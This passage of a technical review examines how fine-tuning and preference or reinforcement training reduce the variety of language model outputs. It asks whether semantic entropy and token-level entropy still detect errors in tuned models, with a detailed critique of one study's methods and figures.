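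This choice entropy fell for all three models on all three sets of questions, though the tuned models were often no more accurate. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many academic subjects, Qwen2.5-7B's choice entropy fell from 0.430 to 0.131 while its accuracy went from 71.8% to 71.7%. Better knowledge can't explain such a large drop when accuracy didn't improve.

### Wordings and meanings

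Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five written explanations for each chosen answer. After tuning, the five explanations overlapped more with one another in all nine pairings. But the share of distinct two-word sequences, a measure of vocabulary richness, fell in six pairings and rose in three.

Tuned models may choose different answers or write longer explanations, and either could affect these scores. A controlled comparison therefore used only CommonsenseQA questions on which both versions of a model chose the same answer, with the explanations cut to equal length. The overlap between explanations still increased in all three models. The share of distinct word pairs rose by about 0.05 for Mistral and Llama and barely changed for Qwen. A tuned model can therefore use a wider range of phrases while its explanations become more alike.

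Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found an even sharper contrast in OLMo 3, an openly documented model family. They tested versions with seven billion parameters, sampling 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. To measure variety of meaning, they converted each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averaged the distance between pairs. This average fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two tuned versions.

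The vocabulary measure, which counts distinct word sequences, stayed level or rose after tuning. For creative writing, one tuned version scored 0.80 on vocabulary, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but the distance between its stories was only 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the base model.

Answers with similar embeddings can still fall into different semantic clusters. Two stories can share a theme and tone but contradict each other about what happened. A classifier that checked for entailment and contradiction still classified the tuned models' stories as logically distinct. Variety was much lower on GSM8K, where the 16 answers were equivalent to only 1.3 distinct ones by a measure based on the same embeddings.

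Some of this loss is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong answers to vary between. On GSM8K, single-answer accuracy rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for one tuned version. To separate this effect from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

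Other studies disagree about whether tuning reduces semantic variety, partly because they measure different things. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories that began "Once upon a time", labelled each story by its content and calculated the entropy of the labels. Tuned models had much lower entropy than base models, and larger tuned models generally had lower entropy than smaller ones.

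By contrast, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found more semantic diversity after tuning, because it counted only valid outputs and tuned models produced more of them. Among valid outputs, preference-tuned models generally had more semantic duplicates than SFT models.

Counting only valid outputs makes sense when the goal is many usable programs or stories. It is less suitable for uncertainty estimation, because semantic entropy must detect disagreement between wrong and right answers.

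Tuning can also reduce variety between answers while increasing it within each one. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output diversity, lists a study in which aligned models' answers differed less from one another but each covered more perspectives. Semantic entropy compares whole answers, so ten identical summaries of a controversy would score zero however many views each described.

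### Token entropy can rise while answers converge

The strongest evidence that these levels are separate comes from RLVR, the training stage that rewards answers a program can check. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 solutions to each problem in several mathematics benchmarks. They calculated the mean token entropy over the solutions and the entropy of the final answers. This answer entropy is count-based semantic entropy with solutions clustered by their final answer, except that all solutions without a finished answer go into a single cluster.

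| Model after RLVR | Token entropy before and after | Answer entropy before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO, 32 billion parameters | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

ProRL's individual tokens became less predictable, but its solutions ended at the same few answers more often. Its answer entropy fell from the equivalent of 3.7 equally likely answers to 1.9.

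RLVR doesn't always raise token entropy. In the AceReason and Skywork models, both entropies fell. ProRL's training included several techniques meant to stop token entropy from collapsing, which may explain why token entropy rose there.

A model with lower token entropy than another can still give more varied answers. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same checkpoint, but Skywork ended with lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) and higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). Wu and colleagues found the same order on all five benchmarks.

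Much of this convergence was towards correct answers, as the gains in accuracy show. But the tuned model no longer solved some problems that the earlier model had solved only rarely. With up to thousands of attempts per question, the first version of ProRL solved 36 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 163 that the starting model had solved at least once.

RLVR can reduce the variety of a text's next step as well as its final answer. *BODHI* (2026) compared RLVR models with distilled models, which had learned by imitating another model's output. It sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 shared beginnings. The RLVR models' continuations had lower semantic entropy in all four model families. In three families, semantic variety fell more than syntactic variety, though one of those three differences could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

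### Does the length of answers change the picture?

Cheng and colleagues, who propose a measure called Canopy Entropy, argue that earlier comparisons were incomplete because they ignored answer length. Tuned models usually write longer answers, and a per-token average doesn't account for the number of tokens. Canopy Entropy instead uses the total entropy of the whole answer, or sequence entropy, averaged over prompts.

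This total fell after tuning in every model on mathematics, coding and sentence completion. On story writing, it fell by 64% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose by 29% for Gemma-3-12B, from 692 to 892 nats. Gemma's branching factor on that task dropped by 75%, so the tuned model had far fewer plausible choices at each token, but its stories were longer by enough to raise the total. Qwen3-8B's total rose by 2%, which is within the margin of error.

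They also found that a base model's longer answers usually had less entropy per token than its shorter ones. Tuning raised the correlation between answer length and entropy per token in 11 of 12 comparisons and made it positive in most of them. Longer answers from these tuned models were therefore not just padded with predictable text.

In their regression, which controls for task, prompt, model family and length, a given difference in entropy per token goes with a larger difference in semantic diversity after fine-tuning. They measured semantic diversity by the distance between embeddings. When entropy per token rises by one standard deviation, the log-odds of the diversity score rise by 0.688 in base models and by 2.011 in tuned ones. They claim that fine-tuning nearly triples the correlation, but these figures are regression slopes.

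That doesn't make the tuned models more diverse. The same regression gives them a penalty of 0.325 at average entropy. Leaving aside the length terms, the difference between a tuned and a base model with the same entropy per token is

$$-0.325 + 1.323R$$

where $R$ is entropy per token in standard deviations from the overall mean. The tuned model has the higher predicted diversity only if $R$ exceeds about 0.25. Since tuning lowers entropy per token, most tuned models should be below that point. At $R = -0.5$, the tuned model's log-odds are 0.99 lower than the base model's.

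The slope may also be steeper for tuned models simply because their entropy is low. Semantic diversity might rise quickly at low entropy and then level off, because answers that are already unrelated can't become much more so. Tuned models would then have a steeper slope even if tuning had not changed how token choices affect meaning.

After tuning, prompts with higher token entropy still tend to get answers that vary more in meaning, which is encouraging for uncertainty estimation. But the regression predicts how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are wrong.

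### Which training stage narrows what?

Researchers were debating the role of RLHF before they had checkpoints to test it on. The forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept returning the same few outputs, such as 97 when someone asked for a random integer, and many readers blamed RLHF. OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples, without RLHF.

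*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the research company Conjecture from around March 2023, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The collapse onto 97 did not recur. On several similar prompts, no model consistently had the lowest entropy.

This evidence was weak, as the post acknowledged, because it came from a handful of prompts and OpenAI's interface didn't reveal the probabilities of all tokens. One commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. The RLHF model's poems all seemed alike to him, and a model could have many choices of wording yet still end every story in a wedding party. Later measurements on OLMo 3 and ProRL showed much the same pattern he described, with varied wording or tokens but converging meanings or answers.

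As the post said, fine-tuning can narrow a model without RLHF. The clearest case in the study by Jang and colleagues is Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose distance to target more than doubled after tuning that its developer describes as supervised, with no RLHF stage. Additional training by itself isn't the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pre-training from the Qwen base model on trillions of tokens, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

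Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning directly. They took the change that SFT made to OLMo-2's weights and added different proportions of it to the base model. The distance to target was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125% of it. The prompt was the same each time, so the weights must be responsible for the increase.

Preference tuning then adds to the effect. In OLMo-2, the distance to target rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. DPO contributed about as much as SFT, and RLVR about a third as much. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) also found that OLMo-2-7B lost diversity at each of these three stages. It had a separate base model read ten answers in sequence and measured how predictable the last one was given the others. This score responds to both repeated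 wording and repeated meaning, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Other measurements divide the blame differently:

| Source | Model and measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, branching factor on stories | −42.3% | −20.5% | not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo-2 13B, branching factor on stories | −14.9% | −25.6% | not measured |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 Think, distance between embeddings | −62% | −4% | +4% |
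| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 Instruct, distance between embeddings | −38% | −23% | −5% |

The percentages for OLMo 3 are shares of the base model's diversity. OLMo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while OLMo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through the same sequence of training stages with different data.

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Think version lost so much variety during SFT because of its training data, which all came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version's SFT started from the already narrow Think checkpoint but used a wider range of sources, and the model regained some of the lost variety.

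The loss of variety is hard to attribute to a single algorithm, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, and SFT on its answers could copy a narrowness that reinforcement learning had produced. Switching off the Think model's written reasoning didn't restore variety in its final answers, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights rather than the format.

SFT doesn't always have a large effect. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) found that SFT barely changed any measure of diversity in the first OLMo model, while DPO made sentence structure less varied and vocabulary more varied.

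The effect of preference tuning on diversity also depends on the SFT that came before it. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise forum posts and tested it on news articles. After SFT on forum posts alone, semantic diversity was 0.46. DPO then reduced it to 0.24 and PPO to 0.21, while KTO, another preference-tuning method, reduced it only to 0.41. When SFT had used news articles, diversity was 0.30 before preference tuning, and no method changed it by more than 0.01. After SFT on pseudolabels, which are machine-written training answers, diversity was only 0.07. DPO left it at 0.07, but PPO raised it to 0.22.

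Reinforcement learning on a learned reward can still narrow a model after SFT. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SFT and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using scores from a reward model. Tomihari compared checkpoints by the entropy of the answer's first token, which is a fair comparison because that token depends only on the prompt. This entropy fell with every pass through the training data. The answers also became more similar in meaning and style.

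Tomihari had each model write several answers and kept the best one. The gap in reward between the SFT and GRPO models shrank as the number of answers grew. The SFT model could often produce good answers already, and reinforcement learning worked partly by making them more frequent.

The results for RLVR are the hardest to reconcile. Wu and colleagues found that it cut answer entropy by roughly half or more in ProRL and DAPO, but the outputs of OLMo 3's Think version became slightly more varied during this stage. Versions of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

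The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. Wu and colleagues measured final answers to mathematics problems, which are close to what RLVR rewards. The figures for OLMo 3 are averages over 15 tasks, including creative writing and summaries, which a checker of mathematical answers does not reward. On GSM8K alone, RLVR reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

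Both SFT and preference tuning can therefore reduce the variety of a model's tokens and meanings. How much of the reduction comes from each depends on the training data and on how narrow the model's outputs already are. RLVR mainly concentrates answers on tasks like those it rewards, and may do so without lowering token entropy. None of these averages measures how often all samples for a question have the same meaning.

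## Does semantic entropy stop working when a tuned model repeats itself?

When every sample repeats the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero. Liu argues that preference tuning makes such repetition common enough that the measure is unreliable on tuned models, and found heavy repetition in one of them, Qwen3-14B. But semantic entropy also scored near chance at detecting errors on that model under a clustering method that found little repetition, and it has detected errors fairly well on several other tuned models.

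Liu, an independent researcher, published the study in March 2026. The revised version contains twenty-five experiments. Liu calls the loss of variety between samples an "alignment tax". In earlier work, including Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, the phrase means the drop in performance on other tasks that can follow alignment.

### How Liu measured repetition

The main experiment used the tuned version of Qwen3-14B and 790 questions from TruthfulQA. All the models ran on one Apple computer, most with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. For each question, Liu used one greedy answer to calculate token-level entropy and ten samples at temperature 1 to calculate semantic entropy. Each answer was at most 40 tokens long.

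A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, graded the answers and marked 54.6% of them correct. Liu checked 175 of these grades against TruthfulQA's reference answers, and 77% agreed. Labelling errors this frequent tend to pull every AUROC towards 0.5.

Liu clustered the samples mainly by comparing their spelling, using the Jaccard similarity of their bigrams. A bigram is a pair of adjacent units of text. Liu specifies the units in only one experiment, where they are characters. The Jaccard similarity of two answers is the number of bigrams they share divided by the number that occur in either. Answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 could join the same cluster.

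This is a crude proxy for meaning. "It is safe" and "it is not safe" share nine of their twelve character bigrams, a similarity of 0.75, so they would share a cluster though they contradict each other. "Yes" and "correct" share no bigrams, though they can mean the same thing. Liu therefore repeated parts of the study with two other methods, one using the similarity of sentence embeddings and the other using entailment, as Kuhn and colleagues did.

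### How often the samples formed one cluster

The single-cluster rate is the share of questions whose samples all fall into one cluster. Liu compared base and tuned models on the first 200 TruthfulQA questions, using bigram overlap.

| Model | Single-cluster rate | Mean number of clusters | Mean semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 | 2.158 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.832 |
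| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 2.170 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 2.024 |
| Zephyr (the same model after DPO) | 4.0% | 8.01 | 1.897 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 | 2.209 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 | 2.123 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 | 2.174 |

Qwen3-14B is the only model in the table with a large change, from 2 single-cluster questions in the first 200 to 57. Two other tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, had single-cluster rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. The tuned Qwen model's rate on all 790 questions was 40.0%, so its rate on the other 590 must have been about 44%. The first 200 were therefore not typical of the dataset.

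Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT, mainly because of the Zephyr chain, where the number of questions with a single cluster rose from three to eight during DPO. Five more questions is little evidence for that claim. The mean number of clusters fell by about 0.6 during both SFT and DPO, so SFT reduced variety as much as DPO did.

The Tülu 3 chain fits the claim even less well. SFT lowered the number of clusters from 9.46 to 9.02, and the later stages raised it to 9.31. Liu cites the p-value for this last change, 0.008, as evidence that DPO reduces diversity, even though the change was an increase. Qwen's developers have not released an SFT-only checkpoint, so nobody can tell how much of the one large effect came from each stage.

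Some of the variety in base models' samples may also come from rambling. A base model often answers a question and then continues with unrelated text, so ten samples with the same answer can share few bigrams. Liu inspected the base model's answers and judged them factually meaningful. Even so, 9.26 clusters in ten samples is high compared with Kuhn and colleagues' base model, which averaged fewer than four on the TriviaQA questions it got wrong. Kuhn and colleagues used short answers and entailment clustering, which probably explains much of the difference.

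Changing the sampling settings didn't remove the tuned Qwen model's repetition. With five samples for each of 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. On the 200 questions, the rate was 33.5% with nucleus sampling, which was set to draw only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

Extra samples made little difference either. On the 790 questions, the rate was 46.3% with three samples, 41.9% with five, and 40.0% with both seven and ten. If most of these questions had a second cluster with a probability of 5%, the rate would have kept falling between seven and ten samples. The alternatives must usually have been much rarer than that, or absent.

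Longer answers had a much larger effect. On 50 questions, the tuned Qwen model's single-cluster rate was 32% with a 40-token limit, 10% with 100 tokens and 8% with 200. The average answer grew from 27 words to 115, so at the 40-token limit, the test compared only about the first quarter of what the model would otherwise have written. Yang and colleagues found that tuning narrows token choices most at the start of an answer, which is the part the limit keeps.

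Liu acknowledges that part of the drop is mechanical, because two long texts can give the same answer and still share fewer bigrams than two short ones. Liu regards the remaining 8% as cases where the answers really do mean the same thing, and says that five questions stayed in one cluster at all three lengths. These figures don't match, since 8% of 50 questions is four.

### The clustering method decides the rate

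On the same 200 questions, the tuned Qwen model's single-cluster rate was 28.5% when answers were clustered by bigram overlap, 71.5% by embeddings and 6% to 9% by entailment. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate was 1% by bigram overlap and 78% or 92% by embeddings at Liu's usual cut-off of 0.85, depending on the embedding model. The table gives Mistral's rates at three cut-offs for embedding similarity.

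| Answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct | Cut-off 0.80 | Cut-off 0.85 | Cut-off 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 TruthfulQA questions, Qwen3-Embedding | 94% | 78% | 14% |
| 50 TruthfulQA questions, Nomic-embed-text | 98% | 92% | 52% |
| 200 TruthfulQA questions, answers up to 200 tokens | 61.5% | 33.5% | 14% |
| 200 WebQuestions questions, answers up to 100 tokens | 77.5% | 58% | 34% |

WebQuestions is a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.90 reduced the first rate in the table from 78% to 14%, so many of the answers must have had similarity scores between those two cut-offs.

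Liu treats the higher embedding rates as evidence that bigram overlap understates the repetition, because tuned models reword answers that mean the same. That must be true of some questions. But embeddings can also merge answers that disagree. Sentence embeddings reflect both topic and wording, and "The capital is Toronto" and "The capital is Vancouver" have the same topic and nearly the same wording. OLMo 3's stories had similar embeddings but were logically distinct.

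The two embedding models also differed on which questions had collapsed. Across the 50 questions, the correlation between their cluster counts was only 0.033. Liu sees this as two independent methods reaching the same conclusion. Most of the counts were 1, and counts that vary little can't correlate strongly. Still, a user needs to know which answers to distrust, and a correlation near zero gives no reason to think that either embedding model identifies them.

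Entailment has the opposite weakness of separating answers that differ in detail, and answers cut off after 40 tokens may stop at different details. Liu's three entailment classifiers formed between 4.7 and 5.4 clusters per question, while bigram overlap formed 3.6, and Liu thinks the classifiers put many paraphrases in separate clusters. The true rate for Qwen is therefore probably above 9%, but none of these methods shows how far above.

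Even rounding the weights can change the single-cluster rate. On 30 questions with a bigram cut-off of 0.6, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a rate of 63.3% with 4-bit weights and 26.7% with 8-bit weights. At a cut-off of 0.7, both rates were 6.7%, which Liu takes as proof that the rounding does no harm. The average similarity between answers was 0.61 with 4-bit weights and 0.58 with 8-bit, so a small shift was enough to move many questions across the 0.6 cut-off.

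These similarities are also hard to reconcile with the 1% rate Liu reports for the same 4-bit model at a cut-off of 0.4. If the average similarity is 0.61, a cut-off of 0.4 should merge nearly everything. The main experiments may have used pairs of words rather than characters.

The paper also gives contradictory results for the effect of the cut-off. In the main text, the single-cluster rate rises as the cut-off becomes stricter, but in the appendix it falls from 59% at a bigram cut-off of 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6. A rise is impossible if answers merge only when their similarity reaches the cut-off.

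### Does repetition explain the low AUROCs?

Liu compared several uncertainty scores on TruthfulQA, using the tuned Qwen model's answers and the smaller model's judgements.

| Score | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token-level entropy of the greedy answer | 790 | 0.599 |
| Dissimilarity between the greedy answer and five samples | 790 | 0.588 |
| Semantic entropy, bigram overlap | 790 | 0.548 |
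| Semantic entropy, embeddings | 790 | 0.542 |
| Semantic entropy, entailment (three classifiers) | 200 | 0.501–0.512 |

Token-level entropy performed significantly better than overlap-based semantic entropy (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests). It was not clearly better than the dissimilarity score (p = 0.65), which also depends on sampling.

Liu explains these results by splitting the questions into two groups. Token-level entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 and semantic entropy 0.500 on questions whose samples formed a single cluster, compared with 0.587 and 0.572 on questions whose samples formed several. Semantic entropy falls clearly behind only on the single-cluster questions.

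But the 0.500 is guaranteed, because every single-cluster question gets the same score, zero. It would be 0.500 even if the model answered 99% of those questions correctly.

A semantic entropy of zero can still be informative when other questions have higher scores. Suppose the samples agree on 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 36 of those right. They disagree on the other 60, and the model gets 30 of those right. Even if semantic entropy can't separate right from wrong answers within either group, its AUROC over all 100 questions is 0.71, because wrong answers are rarer among the questions with zero entropy.

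On TruthfulQA, agreement between samples hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.500 for the single-cluster questions, 0.572 for the others and 0.548 for all 790, which implies that about 42% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones belonged to single-cluster questions. The model was therefore wrong on about 43% of the questions where its samples agreed and 47% of those where they didn't. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may repeat it consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude this kind of error.

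Liu's entailment results are the strongest evidence that repetition doesn't fully explain why semantic entropy fails. They cover the tuned Qwen model's answers to the first 200 questions, and for at most 9% of those questions, all the answers fell into a single cluster. If repetition had been the only problem, semantic entropy should have worked on the other 91% or more.

The size of the damage from ties is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the share of questions with a single cluster, and suppose it is the same among right and wrong answers. Let $A$ be the AUROC on the other questions. A comparison is informative only if both questions have several clusters, so the overall AUROC is

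$$0.5 + (1-s)^2\,(A-0.5)$$

If $s$ is 0.09 and the overall AUROC is 0.511, $A$ is only 0.513. Kuhn and colleagues' best AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.828. A single-cluster rate of 9% would reduce that to 0.77, and reducing it to 0.511 would take a rate of about 82%.

Collapse lowers AUROC more if it is concentrated among wrong answers. Even if the model had been wrong on all of the 9%, the AUROC on the other questions would have been only about 0.64. These calculations are rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.511 runs from 0.419 to 0.594.

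Other clustering results from Liu's appendix are mixed. As the bigram cut-off rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the single-cluster rate roughly halved and the AUROC rose from 0.515 to 0.561. This is some evidence that ties do modest harm. But on the first 200 questions, embeddings gave the best AUROC, 0.609, at a cut-off that put all the samples in one cluster for 71.5% of the questions. That cut-off was the best of several, and it gave only 0.542 on all 790 questions. The 200-question result still shows that semantic entropy can match token-level entropy on a set of questions where most samples agree.

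Liu gives no AUROC for semantic entropy on a base model, so the study can't show that tuning made the measure worse. The base models' answers were almost as varied as possible, which also produces ties. Qwen's base version averaged 9.26 clusters over 200 questions, two of which had only one cluster, so at least a third of the questions must have had all ten samples in different clusters. Those questions all have the maximum semantic entropy of 2.303 nats, so semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.500 among them too. Preference tuning may have replaced ties at maximum entropy with ties at zero.

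The result for token-level entropy is itself not very reliable. In another of Liu's experiments, its AUROC was 0.490 for the same model and the same 790 questions. The marking method can also change the figure. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.571 when Liu marked answers by their word overlap with reference answers and 0.599 when the smaller model judged them.

Liu also split 24 question categories by whether wrong answers tended to have higher token-level entropy than right ones. They did in twelve categories, where the AUROC was 0.658. In the other twelve, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy, and the AUROC was 0.395. On 200 of the questions, adding entropy to a model that already used answer length did not significantly improve it (p = 0.38).

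An AUROC of 0.599 also has limited practical use. Liu converted token-level entropy into a probability of error and measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right). The score was 0.247, barely better than the 0.248 from giving every answer the same 45.4% chance of being wrong.

### Semantic entropy on other tuned models

If tuning generally disabled semantic entropy, its AUROC should be near 0.5 on most tuned models. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, measured the AUROC on three tuned models, using entailment clustering and questions with short factual answers. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and NQ-Open (real Google queries).

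| Tuned model | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.745 | 0.708 | 0.657 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.715 |

All nine figures are well above chance, even though these models repeat wrong answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. The share of errors where all ten outputs had the same meaning must be at least that high, since differently worded outputs can also agree. No cut-off on semantic entropy can catch these errors without rejecting every answer, but the measure still ranked most other answers usefully.

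Liu's own later results are consistent with this. With answers of up to 200 tokens, semantic entropy on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC between 0.625 and 0.639 on TruthfulQA. When Liu clustered answers of that length by embedding, all of a question's sampled answers fell into one cluster 33.5% of the time, but semantic entropy still detected some errors.

Results on newer commercial models are less favourable. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and three other tuned models on seven datasets, clustering the sampled answers by embedding similarity. The share of wrong answers for which all samples fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.481 and 0.624, and it was within 0.02 of chance on four of the seven datasets.

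Those low scores don't always mean that the samples were indistinguishable. Pawar and colleagues also calculated von Neumann entropy, which uses the similarity between each pair of answers instead of sorting them into clusters. For two answers with similarity $c$, it is the Shannon entropy of the pair $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. This gives 0.056 nats for a similarity of 0.98 and 0.199 nats for 0.90, whereas semantic entropy with a clustering cut-off of 0.85 would be zero for both.

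Von Neumann entropy raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on the financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on reading handwritten cheques, so the samples contained useful differences that clustering had removed. On SQuAD the AUROC rose only from 0.481 to 0.549, so the similarities themselves contained little information about errors there. The improvement also depends on the model, because von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 on the same financial summaries with GPT-4.1-mini.

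These models have no public base versions, so the results can't show whether tuning caused the repetition. They do support Liu's finding that token probabilities can still help when all of a question's samples land in one cluster. For such questions, the median token uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But the share of wrong answers with less token uncertainty than the median right answer ranged from 21% to 56% across datasets, and an uninformative score would give about 50%.

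Liu recommends sampling ten answers per question and distrusting sampling-based scores if all ten fall into a single cluster for more than 5% of questions. By that rule, Mistral-7B-Instruct passes when answers are clustered by bigram overlap but fails when they are clustered by embeddings. But a model that knows the answers should also have a high single-cluster rate. A better test compares the error rate on single-cluster questions with the error rate on the others, since semantic entropy is useful when the first rate is much lower. This test needs a few hundred questions with known answers.

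### GSM8K and answer length

Liu found that token-level entropy worked much better on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA, and that wrong GSM8K solutions had 49% more mean entropy than right ones. But Liu gives no AUROC for semantic entropy on GSM8K, so we can't tell from this experiment which measure works better for mathematics or whether the samples repeated themselves.

Counting the tokens in each solution gave an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.724 for maximum entropy. Accuracy was 96.0% on the half of the problems ranked safest by length and 93.2% on the half ranked safest by entropy. Adding entropy to length raised the AUROC by only 0.002, so on this task token-level entropy provided almost no information about errors beyond what length provided.

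Liu suggests that length may simply reflect how hard a problem is, but associates errors with longer solutions in one passage and with shorter ones in another. Length also can't replace entropy in general, because Liu found that it performed close to chance on TruthfulQA.

### Did tuning spare token-level entropy?

Liu explains all these results by arguing that preference tuning removes the differences between samples but can't remove token-level entropy without making the text worse. The supporting measurements come from the Zephyr chain, where mean token-level entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, or 66% of the base value. Liu describes this as token-level entropy surviving while response diversity collapses.

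Mean semantic entropy on the same chain fell from 2.170 nats to 1.897, so Zephyr kept 87% of it. By this comparison, tuning reduced semantic entropy proportionally less than token-level entropy, which is the opposite of Liu's account. DPO lowered token-level entropy by 26% but semantic entropy by only 6%. The single-cluster rate rose, but only to 4%, or eight of the 200 questions.

The result still holds if we take the exponential of each entropy, which gives an effective number of options. This number fell by 33% for tokens, from 3.2 to 2.2, and by 24% for clusters, from 8.8 to 6.7.

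However, percentages on the two scales aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average per token and the other describes whole answers. Liu's semantic entropy here is also based on bigram overlap, so it partly measures wording. The base model's semantic entropy was already at 94% of the maximum for ten samples, so it could have been only slightly higher however varied the answers were.

Suppose a base model had 1,000 equally likely meanings for its answer and tuning cut them to 100. The true semantic entropy would fall by a third, from 6.9 nats to 4.6. Ten samples would nearly always have ten different meanings before tuning and would average about 9.6 afterwards, so the entropy estimated from them would fall by only 2% or 3%. The Zephyr figures could therefore hide a large loss of meanings.

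Qwen3-14B would be a better model for this test, because its mean semantic entropy fell by 61% after tuning, to a level well below the maximum. Liu would need to compare the tuned version's mean token-level entropy of 0.19 nats with the base version's on the same questions to find out which measure fell more.

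## Why might token-level entropy survive tuning, and would removing it make the text worse?

Tuning removed about a third of Zephyr's token-level entropy. Liu attributes what remains to uncertainty that RLHF "cannot fully suppress without degrading generation quality", but doesn't test this. Another possible explanation is that the training objective can make a model more confident on every question without changing which questions are the most uncertain, so exact probabilities may still rank answers when the samples all agree. Low token-level entropy doesn't appear to make single answers worse. Its main drawback is that repeated attempts vary less, which matters for creative work and further training.

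### The optimum of the KL-regularised objective

RLHF and DPO share the KL-regularised objective, and Rafailov and colleagues give its optimum in closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. To see why this is the best distribution, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective for a single prompt:

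$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more tuning favours the answer with the higher reward. With two answers, $a$ and $b$, tuning multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by $\exp((r_a - r_b)/\beta)$. Xiao and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* in which 51% of labellers prefer $a$. An accurate reward model would then score $a$ only 0.04 points higher than $b$. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the optimal policy chooses $a$ 51% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 60% at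 $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty, it always chooses $a$.

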